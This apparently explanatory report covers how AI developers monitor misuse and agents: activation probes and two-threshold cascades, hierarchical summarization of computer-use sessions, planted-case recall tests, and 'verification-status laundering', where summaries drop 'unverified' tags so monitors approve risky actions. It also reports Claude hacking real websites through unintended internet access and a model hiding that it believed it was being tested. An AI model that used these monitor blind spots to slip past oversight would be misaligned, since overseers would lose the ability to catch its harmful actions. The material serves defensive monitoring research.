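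Training the attention probe on long prompts worked at least as well but took 22 times the resources. An automated search through about 2,500 designs also produced rules based on maxima, and its final design had an overall error of 2.53%.

The "highest running average" rule in the table flagged nearly one in seven long harmless prompts, and it resembles the rule that Anthropic's deployed probe applies. The two probes differ in other ways, including their training and the number of layers they read, so the result may not apply to Anthropic's. Anthropic's published comparison of probes stopped at 20,000 tokens, so it can't show whether the result applies.

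The overall error combines nine error rates. According to the paper, a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack, but the published totals are correct only if it counts 25 times as much. With the stated weights, the selected probe would have an error of about 4.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash about 3.1%. Gemini 2.5 Flash does better under either weighting, which contradicts the paper's statement that one of its probes outperforms every language model tested. The probes offer similar accuracy at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

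Pooling doesn't explain all of the misses. The selected probe missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14%. When another model had rewritten attacks to hide their purpose, the probe missed 42% and Flash missed 21%. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do little against attackers who adapt to the defence.

### One threshold or two

Google DeepMind's cascade uses a probe to score each prompt against two thresholds. The system allows prompts that score below the lower threshold and flags those that score above the upper one. Gemini 2.5 Flash reads only the prompts in between, where the probe is unsure.

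To place the thresholds, Kramár and colleagues start by sending every prompt to the language model. They then move prompts to the probe, starting with the highest and lowest scores, and track how the number of errors changes. At first the errors can fall, because the probe is sometimes right about extreme cases that the language model gets wrong, so a cascade can make fewer errors than either part alone. The best combination had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost.

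The evidence for the lower error is weak because the margins of uncertainty overlap and the researchers used the test data to pick the best point on the curve. They also give two figures for the share of prompts the language model had to read, 8% in one place and about 3% in another.

An invented example shows how this rule differs from Anthropic's. Suppose 10,000 conversations include 100 harmful ones, and the probe scores them as follows.

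| Probe score | Harmful | Harmless | With one threshold | With two thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 10 | 9,000 | Allow | Allow |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 30 | 850 | Language model decides | Language model decides |
| Above 0.8 | 60 | 50 | Language model decides | Flag |

Suppose also that the language model catches 90% of the harmful conversations it reads and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones. For simplicity, this example uses the language model's output alone instead of Anthropic's weighted sum.

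| Result | One threshold | Two thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations the language model reads | 990 | 880 |
| Harmful conversations caught | 81 | 87 |
| Harmful conversations missed | 19 | 13 |
| Harmless conversations flagged | 18 | 67 |

With two thresholds, the system catches six more harmful conversations because the language model cannot clear those the probe flagged with high confidence. For the same reason, it cannot correct the probe's 50 high-confidence false alarms. That may be acceptable if a flag only puts a conversation in a queue for review. If a flag leads to a refusal, flagging 67 of 9,900 harmless users is hard to justify when another rule flags 18. Anthropic's weighted sum is a compromise, since a high probe score still counts after the language model has read the exchange.

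Both rules miss the ten harmful conversations that score below 0.2. A perfect language model would raise the number caught to only 90 in either system. Moving the upper threshold doesn't help catch the other ten, because it affects only conversations that the system already flags or escalates.

The only way to recover lost conversations within the cascade is to lower the bottom threshold. If five of the ten lost conversations score between 0.1 and 0.2, along with 1,500 harmless ones, lowering the threshold to 0.1 raises the maximum number of harmful conversations the cascade can catch to 95. The language model would then have to read 1,505 more conversations, about 300 for each additional harmful one it could catch.

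How much a real system loses in this way depends on how often its first stage is confidently wrong. The loss was large in the cascade that Majhi and colleagues built, because its word-frequency classifier confidently cleared most attacks from unfamiliar sources. Widening the band of scores that the cascade escalates to its neural model, from 0.05 to 0.15 on either side of the midpoint, raised F1 on those attacks from 0.478 to 0.573, compared with 0.981 for the neural model alone. On familiar traffic, the wider band changed F1 by no more than 0.002 and added a millisecond or two of delay, so a test on familiar traffic would have given no reason to widen it.

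A band of fixed width can also escalate too much. Majhi and colleagues applied theirs to a toxic-comment classifier whose best cut-off was far from the midpoint. The band escalated 99.5% of the comments and saved almost nothing.

A probe uses a large language model's internal representation of the text, so it should be less easily misled by unfamiliar vocabulary than a word counter. But Kramár and colleagues don't report how many of the attacks their probe missed scored below the lower threshold. The share of rewritten attacks that the second stage can't recover could therefore be anywhere from almost none to the full 42%. Anyone running such a cascade can measure this share by counting, for each type of attack, how many known attacks score below the threshold.

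Kramár and colleagues advise against escalating conversations at random to recover some of these misses, because an attacker can resubmit a prompt until it gets through. They also prove that the combination of thresholds with the lowest error never needs randomness.

### What activations can and cannot tell a monitor

A probe uses the activations of the model it guards, so it is tied to that model. A company can keep the same text classifier when it updates its chatbot, but the update may change what the activations mean. According to *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026), earlier studies usually tested probes on the model version they were developed for, so it is unclear how well a probe works after a routine update.

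Probes can also look for misconduct by the model itself. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that probes for sabotage outperformed every text monitor that read only the model's actions, and cost far less to run. False alarms may still be a problem in practice. A probe of this kind can also only be as accurate as the model's own belief about what it is doing, so it may miss damage the model does by mistake.

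Monitors of this type are becoming more important because models write down less of their reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. A monitor that reads the model's written reasoning can't find a plan that the model never wrote down.

Lindsey, who is on the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside its models, argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. One way to make activations readable is to translate them into ordinary text.

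*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that translates a model's activations into text. One copy of the model writes a description of an activation, and another copy tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activation. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. A probe scores something its developers chose in advance, whereas a description can reveal something they hadn't thought to look for.

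But the description is also the output of a front end, and a judge that reads it depends on what it includes. The training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being faithful or even readable, although Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training. Even so, a description can preserve most of an activation and still omit the one detail that would have revealed a planned deception to the judge.

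## Summaries as the basis for monitoring agents that use a computer

The chatbot monitors at Anthropic and Google DeepMind judge one exchange or one prompt at a time, but some misuse of AI agents only shows up across many sessions. In October 2024, Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer by receiving screenshots and controlling the mouse and keyboard. The 2026 version offers 17 actions, including clicking, typing and zooming, according to Anthropic's *Computer use tool*. A user who asks the model to click a button on a website may be testing the site, but the same request could come from a click farm, which clicks on advertisements thousands of times to defraud the companies that pay for them.

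*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes the system that Anthropic built to address a limit of ordinary classifiers. These classifiers reduce each interaction to a score, and a company can add up the scores to find accounts with many violations. But if every click scores 0.01, a tester with 5,000 clicks and a fraudster with 5,000 clicks have the same total. The scores don't record which button was clicked on which site, so they can't be used to tell the two accounts apart.

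Developers also train classifiers to detect harms they have named in advance, and in 2024 nobody knew what people would do with a model that could use a computer. To look for new harms, Sumers and colleagues chose *hierarchical summarization*, in which a language model summarizes each interaction and then summarizes the summaries. They thought that having staff read traffic that no classifier had flagged would be impractical at Anthropic's scale and could threaten users' privacy.

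### From screenshots to a usage report

One interaction (a prompt and the model's reply) can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images. A language model condenses it to a few hundred tokens in a fixed structure that covers what the user wanted, any real-world effects, and details such as the language used. Anthropic has not published the summarizer's exact instructions, because they could help people attack it.

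A model can read only one full interaction at a time, but its context window can hold hundreds of summaries. After summarization, a model reads a set of summaries, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the user's activity and the harm it might cause. The report cites representative interactions so that a reviewer can check the report against them.

Suppose a user has 300 interactions of 200,000 tokens each, or 60 million tokens. At 300 tokens per summary, the model that writes the report receives 90,000 tokens. A 1,500-token report has room for five tokens per interaction. That is enough to report a click farm, because one sentence can describe 300 similar interactions. One dangerous session among 299 ordinary ones will appear in the report only if the model identifies it as important both when summarizing the session and when summarizing the summaries.

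A harm rating determines what people review. The instructions define several tiers of harm, with examples, and the model assigns a tier as part of its summary. It can use the original when it rates a single interaction, but only the summaries when it rates a user's overall activity.

The method comes from research on how people can supervise AI on tasks that take too long to check. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI trained a model to summarize sections of novels and then summarize those summaries. People could evaluate the results quickly without reading the books.

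Researchers have since borrowed Anthropic's version to study how agents change during training. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) condenses records of about 50,000 tokens to about 10,000, then condenses each batch of 36 summaries into a single summary of 10,000 tokens. The first step reduces the text to about a fifth of its length, whereas Anthropic's reduces it to about one part in several hundred. Omissions also matter less in this study, because the summaries are used only to suggest hypotheses.

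### What the system caught

At launch, Anthropic used classifiers and instructions to the model to prevent misuse it expected, such as creating social media accounts. It used the summaries to find misuse it had not expected. Sumers and colleagues report that the summaries caught both attempted and actual misuse. Claude regularly refused prohibited requests, and the most harmful behaviour they saw from real users was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces.

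The system also flagged attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives, which its list of harms did not cover. It could do this because the model's instructions were to flag overtly harmful use even if the list didn't describe it. This is an advantage over a classifier trained on a fixed list, but explosives are an easy case, since a capable model can recognize the danger without a list.

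By August 2025, Anthropic was also using the method to look for harmful cyber activity. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) gives automated influence operations as another example of misuse that may be visible only in aggregate. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's account of a company document, Anthropic has caught several attacks made through compromised accounts only by looking across many requests over time. This is one reason it wants to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days.

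A little marketplace spam is a reassuring result only if the system would have caught worse things had they occurred.

### What the quality ratings measure

Anthropic's staff compared summaries of computer-use interactions with the originals. They rated whether each summary was accurate (contained nothing invented) and complete (captured everything important), answering "yes", "mostly", "partially" or "no", where "mostly" allowed for minor deficiencies. They rated 96% of the summaries "mostly" or better for accuracy and 98% for completeness, which they considered good enough for judging harm. Between 94% and 96% therefore passed both tests, depending on how much the failures overlapped.

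A monitor's recall depends more on whether summaries leave things out than on whether they invent details. An invented detail often causes a false alarm, which a reviewer can correct by opening the original, but an omission can hide the harm entirely.

The 98% is an average, and harmful sessions are so rare in ordinary traffic that they hardly affect an average. If *h* is the share of sessions that are harmful, and the gap is the share of summaries that omit something important, then

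average gap = h × gap among harmful sessions + (1 − h) × gap among harmless sessions

In a hypothetical set of 100,000 sessions, 100 are harmful and 2,000 have incomplete summaries, and an incomplete summary of a harmful session always hides the harm.

| Incomplete, of 100 harmful sessions | Incomplete, of 99,900 harmless sessions | Complete overall | Highest possible recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,998 | 98% | 98% |
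| 60 | 1,940 | 98% | 40% |
| 100 | 1,900 | 98% | 0% |

If no more than 2% of sessions are harmful, an average gap of 2% is compatible with any gap among the harmful ones.

Unlike ordinary traffic, Anthropic's sample included sessions in which staff had deliberately tried to misuse the model. Sumers and colleagues call the sample "diversified" but give neither its size nor the proportion of such sessions. If these sessions made up half of the sample, the gap among them was at most 4%, because that alone would account for the whole 2% average. If they made up a tenth, it could have been as high as 20%. Even a low figure would apply mainly to the kinds of misuse that staff thought of trying.

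### Clio and the summaries of flagged conversations

Another Anthropic system provides some direct evidence on harmful conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool for learning what large numbers of people use Claude for without staff reading their conversations. A model writes a short description of each conversation, leaving out private details. Software groups similar descriptions into clusters, and a model titles each cluster. Hierarchical summarization, by contrast, examines individual users in depth and is designed only to find misuse.

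After computer use launched in October 2024, Anthropic ran Clio on a large sample of computer-use conversations to look for safety problems nobody had predicted. Clio also revealed a network of automated accounts that were generating keywords for search-engine spam, although no single conversation broke the rules. But Clio shows only patterns that recur across many conversations. Tamkin and colleagues say it is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse and can't prove that a harmful pattern is absent.

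Reviewers compared 200 summaries with the original conversations. They judged 93% of the summaries accurate in a random sample of 100, and 98% in a sample of 100 that Anthropic's safety tools had flagged. The main fault was that summaries of long conversations on several topics sometimes left out some of the user's requests, though they typically kept the more harmful ones.

This suggests that summaries preserve harmful content better than other content, which makes the worst rows of the table less likely. But chance could explain the difference between 93% and 98% in samples this small, and every flagged conversation was suspicious enough for an automated tool to detect. The conversations were also much shorter than many computer-use sessions. Clio's cost estimate assumes an average conversation of 1,000 tokens, condensed to 100.

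A test on invented conversations gave the opposite result, with Clio assigning 94% of ordinary conversations to the right topic but 84% of concerning ones. Tamkin and colleagues attribute the difference partly to overlap between the concerning topics and partly to Claude's evasiveness about them, which probably also made the test conversations worse.

### When reviewers open only what looks alarming

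Staff found it harder to rate the reports on each user, which draw more abstract conclusions, so they checked these reports during their normal work. A reviewer read the report first and, if it seemed to indicate a violation, opened the interactions it cited and a random sample of others. Anthropic then measured the precision and recall of the harm ratings against the reviewers' conclusions.

This is a good way to find false alarms. The random sample also protects a user whose report cites a few unrepresentative interactions. But as in the refund example, nobody opens the original interactions when the report looks harmless.

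Suppose 50 of 10,000 users are misusing the model. The reports reveal the problem for 35 of them, and the harm rating flags 30 of those. Reviewers who read all 10,000 reports would confirm 35 cases and calculate a recall of 30/35, or 86%. The true recall is 30/50, or 60%, but the reviewers would miss the other 15 users because they look harmless in the reports. A perfect harm rating would raise the true recall to only 70%, while the measured recall would be 100%.

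A much larger review in 2026 had the same weakness. For almost a year, Anthropic's contractors had used its models without the filters that block help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 then read every message the contractors had sent and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate attack tests. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the attack tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

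That is good evidence about the 62 transcripts. But staff reportedly read only transcripts the model had flagged, so the conclusion that no serious misuse took place depends on Sonnet 5's recall, which this check could not measure.

### Planting known cases

A company can measure how often its monitoring misses harmful sessions by planting sessions it knows are harmful and counting how many reach a reviewer. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reports a small test of this kind on the system that monitors Claude's work inside the company. In this system, AI monitors first read agents' transcripts, and hierarchical summarization later helps select which flagged transcripts researchers see. A poor summary therefore can't cause the monitors to miss anything, but it can keep a flagged transcript from reaching a researcher.

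The later stage filters out 95% of the flags it receives, and about 30 summaries a week reach a researcher. Staff inserted five transcripts from an internal attack exercise into a day's traffic, and this stage surfaced four of them. With only five planted cases, the true success rate could be anywhere from 28% to 99%. If 40 of 50 had surfaced, the range would be 66% to 90%. Anthropic acknowledges that it regularly changes the filters without measuring the effect on recall.

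The monitors flagged two real incidents in which Claude Mythos Preview accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs, but the system failed to surface them. Anthropic thinks this was probably because the later stage emphasizes the most dangerous kinds of misconduct. In the explosives case, broad instructions helped the model flag a harm that nobody had listed, but here narrow priorities seem to have kept harms from being surfaced. Rating the summaries for accuracy and completeness might not have exposed this problem, because even a good summary can rank too low for anyone to read.

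### Random checks of sessions that raised no alarm

Reading a random sample of unflagged sessions can reveal harms that nobody thought to plant. If a check finds a harmful session, comparing its summary with the raw record can show whether the summary or the harm rating was at fault.

As with chatbot conversations, missed sessions are rare among the unflagged ones. In the middle row of the table, the system can catch at most 40 harmful sessions. If it catches all 40 and raises no false alarms, the 60 it misses are among 99,960 unflagged sessions. A random check of 1,000 of these has a 45% chance of including at least one harmful session. If reviewers find none, they can be 95% confident only that the system missed fewer than about 300. With 300 misses and 40 catches, recall would be 12%. Reviewers would have to open about 24,000 sessions and find no harmful ones to show that recall is at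 least 80%.

Reviewers can do better by concentrating on sessions where misses are more likely. Clio's results suggest checking long sessions with several different tasks, because summaries of such conversations most often left something out. If these sessions make up a tenth of the total and contain 48 of the 60 misses, checking 1,000 of these sessions at random has a 99% chance of finding at least one miss. Some checks should still cover the remaining sessions, in case the misses are not concentrated this way.

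A model can also do the first reading. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate the harmfulness of a random sample of conversations from 1 to 5, to look for harmful ones that Anthropic's chat classifiers had missed. They then compared the average rating in each cluster with the share of conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71, but the classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text and flagged only 31% of a cluster of unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes.

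This reduces the privacy problem, because staff don't have to read large numbers of ordinary conversations. But it can't reveal harms that both the model and the classifiers overlook, and an average over a cluster can hide an isolated case.

Isolated cases can be serious. The blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Claude had unintended internet access in 141,006 evaluation runs and hacked real websites in three incidents. As of April 2026, Anthropic's monitoring did not cover most evaluations, though the company logged most of them. According to a letter from the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, the earliest incident went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

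If each incident took place in a separate run, a random check of 1,000 runs would have had a 2% chance of including at least one of them. A 95% chance would have required reading about 89,000 runs, which would need software. For harms this rare, random checks by people can help to estimate how well a monitor works, but they can't make up for leaving sessions unmonitored. By the end of August, Anthropic had extended its monitoring to most other internal uses of its most advanced agents, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

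## Warnings that disappear when one AI component summarizes for another

A summary can hide a harmful act from a monitor by leaving it out, which is the main risk when companies monitor computer use through summaries. It can also describe the act correctly but omit a one-word warning that should have stopped it. This can happen when several AI components write for one another. For example, one plans an action, a second summarizes the plan, a third stores a shorter version in memory, and a monitor reads that version and approves or refuses the action.

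Suppose a planner proposes to give a contractor temporary access to a company's analytics dashboard. Its note to the next component reads "(UNVERIFIED) Planner-Agent asserts that this action is authorized". By the time the note reaches the monitor, it may read "this action is authorized", without the warning that nobody checked the claim. *Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, 2026) calls this *verification-status laundering*.

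Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) had already described a broader version of the problem in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*. An agent may consult a second language model as a "tool", and the software then records that model's opinion as an observation, alongside database results. A weakly supported claim is then treated as more credible just because it came through an interface the system trusts. They argued this from the design of common agent software and took no measurements, whereas Hu measured the effect on a monitor's decisions.

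### One claim in four versions

Hu wrote 40 risky actions and 16 safe, routine ones, such as restarting a test server. The risky actions, such as paying a $480 refund or merging code with one approval instead of the required two, are acceptable only if someone has verified the authorization. Hu left out obviously harmful actions because a capable monitor would refuse them regardless of the note.

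Each monitor judged every action four times. The note made no claim of authorization, made the claim marked as unverified, made the bare claim, or made the claim marked as verified. The main measure compares the middle two:

status-loss effect = approval rate with the bare claim − approval rate with the claim marked unverified

Hu tested eleven monitors. Nine were open-weight models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and for these the approval rate is the average probability that the model answers "approve". The other two were hosted models, and for these Hu counted approvals among five sampled answers. These are the results for seven of the monitors on the risky actions.

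| Monitor | No claim | Marked unverified | Bare claim | Marked verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24% | 5% | 60% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75% | 9% | 98% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30% | 50% | 88% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40% | 6% | 99% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77% | 48% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 92% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The first five monitors approved far more actions when the warning disappeared. Restoring the lost words changes their decisions, so the fault lies in the front end. Qwen2.5-3B and Mistral-7B approved nearly everything even with the warning present, which is an error of judgement that a perfect handoff would not fix. Qwen2.5-3B seems to have treated any mention of authorization as permission, because it approved only 4% of the actions when the note didn't mention authorization. The four monitors not in the table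 approved between 65% and 89% with the warning present.

Qwen2.5-14B approved 75% of risky actions when the note contained no claim about authorization and 9% when it contained a claim marked as unverified. This monitor therefore approves far fewer risky actions from a planner that honestly labels its unverified claims than from one that doesn't mention authorization.

The marked and bare versions differ by more than one word, because Hu also removed "Planner-Agent asserts that". To separate the effect of naming the source from the effect of saying that nobody had checked the claim, Hu tried a note that only attributed the claim to the requester. Llama-3.1-8B approved only 19%, but Qwen2.5-14B approved 87%, so naming the source is not a dependable substitute for saying that nobody checked. An explicit warning worked best, reducing approvals to zero on all three monitors Hu tested it on.

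Most of these models are small, and all except DeepSeek-V4-Flash date from 2024. DeepSeek-V4-Flash showed the largest effect, so the problem doesn't seem to be confined to older models, though one model is weak evidence. Hu also devised the actions so that authorization would be the deciding factor.

Hu found smaller effects on two test sets built by other researchers, WildGuard and ATBench. In these tests, Hu removed only the word "(UNVERIFIED)" and kept the statement that a supervisor had reported the authorization. Averaged over nine open-weight monitors, removing the word raised approvals of harmful prompts in WildGuard from 22.5% to 29.8% and approvals of unsafe tool calls in ATBench from 62.9% to 73.5%. Many of these requests are harmful with or without authorization, so the tag can be expected to matter less.

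### Where the warning goes missing

Hu then checked how often ordinary components drop the warning when nobody is attacking the system. Two strong models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, labelled 60 summaries and 250 memory notes without being told which component had written them.

The summaries lost the status outright in 10–13% of cases. Almost all of these losses came from the smallest summarizer, with 1.5 billion parameters, which dropped the status in five to seven of its twelve summaries. The other four summarizers dropped it once between them. Memory notes lost it in 36% to 90% of cases, depending on the model.

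Llama-3.1-8B kept the status in all twelve of its summaries but lost it in 90% of its memory notes, so lack of ability can't explain the loss. More likely, the model cuts whatever looks inessential because a memory note has to be short, though the texts and instructions also differed between the two tests.

No person checked the labels, which varied widely between labelling models. GPT-4o-mini labelled 75% of the summaries as having lost the status, about six times as many as the stronger models did for the same summaries. An operator who audits handoffs with a cheap model could therefore get a badly wrong figure.

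*Lost Before Translation* (Ghafouri and Ferrara, 2026) also finds that qualifications are among the first details lost. The study had Gemini 3.0 Flash pass a 195-word news article along a chain of 100 steps, with the instruction to share the important parts. On average, about 9 of 26 details survived, and most of the loss happened in the first 20 steps. Names and places tended to last, while hedges, quotations and attributions disappeared. Readers rated the final texts from such chains as more credible than the originals.

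Something similar happens in *compaction*, when a long-running agent replaces its own history with a summary to save space. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that in real sessions between users and agents, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what not to do six times as often as descriptions of what to build. Compaction may also drop a note that nobody has checked an approval, because such a note, like a prohibition, doesn't look like part of the task.

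### Caution and discrimination

Hu measured the effect of a whole chain by combining a small summarizer (Qwen2.5-1.5B), a memory compressor (Qwen2.5-7B) and a separate monitor. Risky approvals rose from 0–5% with the warning intact to 57–81% after the chain.

The warning had also made the monitors refuse safe requests, which the table counts as false alarms because it treats every refusal as a flag. These figures alone may therefore overstate how much the chain harmed the monitors.

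| Monitor | Recall, warning intact | False alarms | Gap | Recall, after the chain | False alarms | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95% | 57% | 0.38 | 19% | 0% | 0.19 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 96% | 47% | 0.49 | 33% | 0% | 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100% | 100% | 0.00 | 43% | 0% | 0.43 |
| Average | 97% | 68% | 0.29 | 32% | 0% | 0.32 |

Losing the warning barely changed the average gap between recall and false alarms. It mostly raised the monitors' threshold for refusing an action. Two of the three monitors became worse at telling risky actions from safe ones, while Qwen2.5-14B improved. It had refused everything with the warning, but without it refused 43% of risky actions and no safe ones.

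The pattern was the same on WildGuard, where removing the tag raised approvals of harmless prompts from 61% to 73%, a larger increase than for harmful prompts. On ATBench, approvals rose by 11 points for unsafe tool calls and 7 points for safe ones.

The warning still carried useful information. The table compares risky actions with safe ones, which a monitor can partly tell apart by looking at the actions themselves. But the monitor can learn only from the note whether someone has verified an action's authorization. Hu writes that the more cautious monitors don't distinguish verified from unverified authorization, but the first table contradicts this for risky actions. Qwen2.5-14B approved 9% of them with an unverified claim and 98% with a verified one.

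That ability depends entirely on the label. If the handoff reduces both kinds of claim to "this action is authorized", no monitor can tell a verified request from an unverified one, because the text is identical. In practice, all eleven monitors approved bare claims about as often as verified ones, with a difference of no more than six points.

### Words that survive without their effect

When Hu replaced the small summarizer with Llama-3.1-8B, the share of final notes that still contained some wording about verification rose from 59% to 98%. Risky approvals fell by only 10 points, from 58% to 48% on one monitor and from 53% to 43% on another, and the samples are too small to be sure the drop is real. With the original warning, the rates were 0–4%.

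Hu's explanation is that the caveat was no longer connected to the claim. A typical note read that the action "is authorized and within policy. Verification not available." The authorization is now the main statement, and it is unclear what the second sentence refers to. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) uses the term *constraint drift* for cases like this, where a constraint still appears in a summary but no longer governs the action.

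In another of Hu's tests, a monitor read the Llama summaries directly, without a memory step, and approvals rose by only 6 points. So the second rewriting, in the memory step, probably did the most to weaken the caveat, even though counting the surviving words would not have shown this.

This case is hard to classify as either a front-end error or an error of judgement. An ideal judge could have worked out that "Verification not available" applied to the authorization, so the best possible performance may hardly have changed. But the front end made the information harder for real judges to use, whereas decryption makes it easier. An auditor who checked only whether the words were still there would have blamed the monitor.

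### Repairs made in the text

Hu tried to fix the status-loss effect by telling six open-weight monitors that an authorization counts only if someone has explicitly verified it. The effect disappeared on Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B but grew on Qwen2.5-1.5B, and Llama-3.1-8B began refusing many safe requests even when their authorization was marked as verified.

Monitors that follow the instruction treat an unlabelled claim as unverified, whereas by default they treated it as verified. A lost label therefore risks a false alarm instead of a miss. For a payment or a deletion, a false alarm is usually the better mistake, because someone whose request is refused will complain. But the handoffs may also drop "VERIFIED" labels, and if an operator's memory component loses most of them, many legitimate requests would be refused.

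Hu also tried restoring the warning by adding a tag to the end of each of the 15 risky notes whose status the chain had removed. Approvals fell from 85% to 69% on Llama-3.1-8B, from 73% to 55% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 68% to 41% on Qwen2.5-14B. These rates were still far above the 0–8% for the original notes. A tag next to the claim worked better than one at the end, but only four of the 15 notes still contained the claim.

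The other eleven notes had lost both the warning and the authorization claim. Even if the monitors approved all four notes that kept the claim, the totals mean they also approved more than half of these eleven. Laundering is therefore only part of what went wrong. Some of the approved notes contained no authorization claim; they had only lost the information that would have given the monitor a reason to flag them.

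Asking the summarizer to preserve the source and status of each claim worked better than either of these repairs, removing the effect completely on two models and partly on the Qwen models. This addresses the problem at the summarizing step, but it relies on a language model to follow an instruction every time.

### Verification status as data

Hu proposes storing the verification status as structured data attached to the specific claim, rather than relying on prose. The monitor would read that data directly before approving an action. Hu did not build such a system.

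A structured format does not reliably preserve a status if a language model still rewrites it. Hu sent the same status through two summarizers in different formats. Llama-3.1-8B preserved it in every case when it was written as ordinary prose but in only 10% of cases when it was a JSON field. Qwen2.5-7B did the opposite, preserving about 86% of the JSON fields and less than a quarter of the prose versions. Ordinary software has to copy the status separately so that it bypasses the summarizer. *Governance Decay* (2026) similarly recommends pinning an agent's safety rules outside the part of the context that compaction rewrites.

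In *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Cao and Dou (2026) had models copy claims along a chain of five agents. The available evidence neither supported nor contradicted these claims. The agents passed them on either as plain text or with a record of each claim's status, source, evidence and history. When all five agents ran on the same model, 63% of claims kept their meaning as plain text and 97% did with the record. When each agent ran on a different model, the figures were 31% and 96%.

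This is a large improvement, but Cao and Dou did not test which part of the record produced it. Asking an agent to return the claim in a separate field may simply encourage it to copy the claim word for word. Agents reproduced the full record less reliably, getting all of it right in 84–94% of cases when the models were the same and in only 65% for one model in the mixed chain. No monitor acted on the results, so the effect on decisions is unknown.

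A stricter design uses an ordinary program, rather than the language model, to check whether an action is authorized. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, simulated workflows such as paying an expense claim, in which the payment tool checks a signed proof of authorization before it acts. When the proof was invalid, Nemotron 3 Super and Llama 4 Maverick still requested the action in 52% and 54% of trials, compared with 1% or less for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5. The tool carried out none of the requests. This result was certain in advance because the check didn't depend on a language model, and that certainty is an advantage in a safeguard.

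A valid proof shows who approved something but not that they were right to. An attacker needs to compromise one signer if one signature is enough, or two if the rule requires two out of three. Zhu and colleagues showed that a false claim with enough compromised signatures passes the check. The approach also works only for facts that someone can sign. An agent's remark that a customer "seemed happy with the refund" has no signature, so a monitor would still have to judge it as text.

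### Showing later stages the original

Another way to deal with a lossy handoff is to let the later component read what the earlier one read. In *The Decomposition Tax*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured how much this helps, using mathematics problems rather than monitoring decisions.

They split the work of solving a problem among several calls to the same model. In the main four-stage version, the first call lists the quantities in the problem and what it asks for, and the last gives the answer. In one arrangement, each stage after the first saw only the previous stage's output. In the other, each stage also saw the original problem, with the same instructions and the same limit on the length of its output. The *decomposition tax* is the difference in accuracy:

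tax = accuracy with the original problem shown − accuracy without it

The researchers tested 21 open-weight models on 200 problems from each of two collections. The table shows results for four of these models on one of the collections, MATH-500.

| Model | Previous output only | Original also shown | Tax | One call, no stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.0% | 55.5% | 40.5 points | 79.5% |
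| Gemma 4 12B | 45.0% | 82.0% | 37.0 points | 86.5% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 55.5% | 78.0% | 22.5 points | 81.5% |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 55.5% | 65.5% | 10.0 points | 71.0% |

Gemma 3 12B had the largest loss in the main tests. Where a single call clearly beat the staged version, showing the original text again typically recovered 63% of the difference. The rest may come from splitting the work into stages.

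The gain came from the content of the problem, not from the longer input. When Bu and colleagues kept the problem's layout but masked all but at most one word, accuracy did not improve. Showing half of the words produced almost none of the gain.

In a pipeline with one lossy handoff, showing the original problem to the stage after the loss helped more than showing it to the stage before, on all seven models tested. On MATH-500, showing it to the earlier stage was slightly worse than no repair. If this carries over to monitoring, an operator who can show the original to only one component should choose the monitor over the summarizer.

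The wording of the first instruction also made a large difference. A stage told to list the numerical quantities lost much less when it was also told to keep "every relationship stated between them", and the drop in Gemma 3 12B's score shrank from 36.5 points to 7. A verification status is also a relationship, between a claim and the person who checked it, so a summarizer told only to list the actions and approvals in a log would probably lose it.

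These sizes may not carry over to monitors. On a simple task with letters instead of numbers, the tax was smaller in all four comparisons, which covered only two models. An agent's full log, unlike a mathematics problem, is also often too long to repeat at every stage. A monitor could instead be given only the original message where a claim first appeared. The poor result with half of the problem suggests that partial originals may not work well, but those excerpts were not chosen for relevance.

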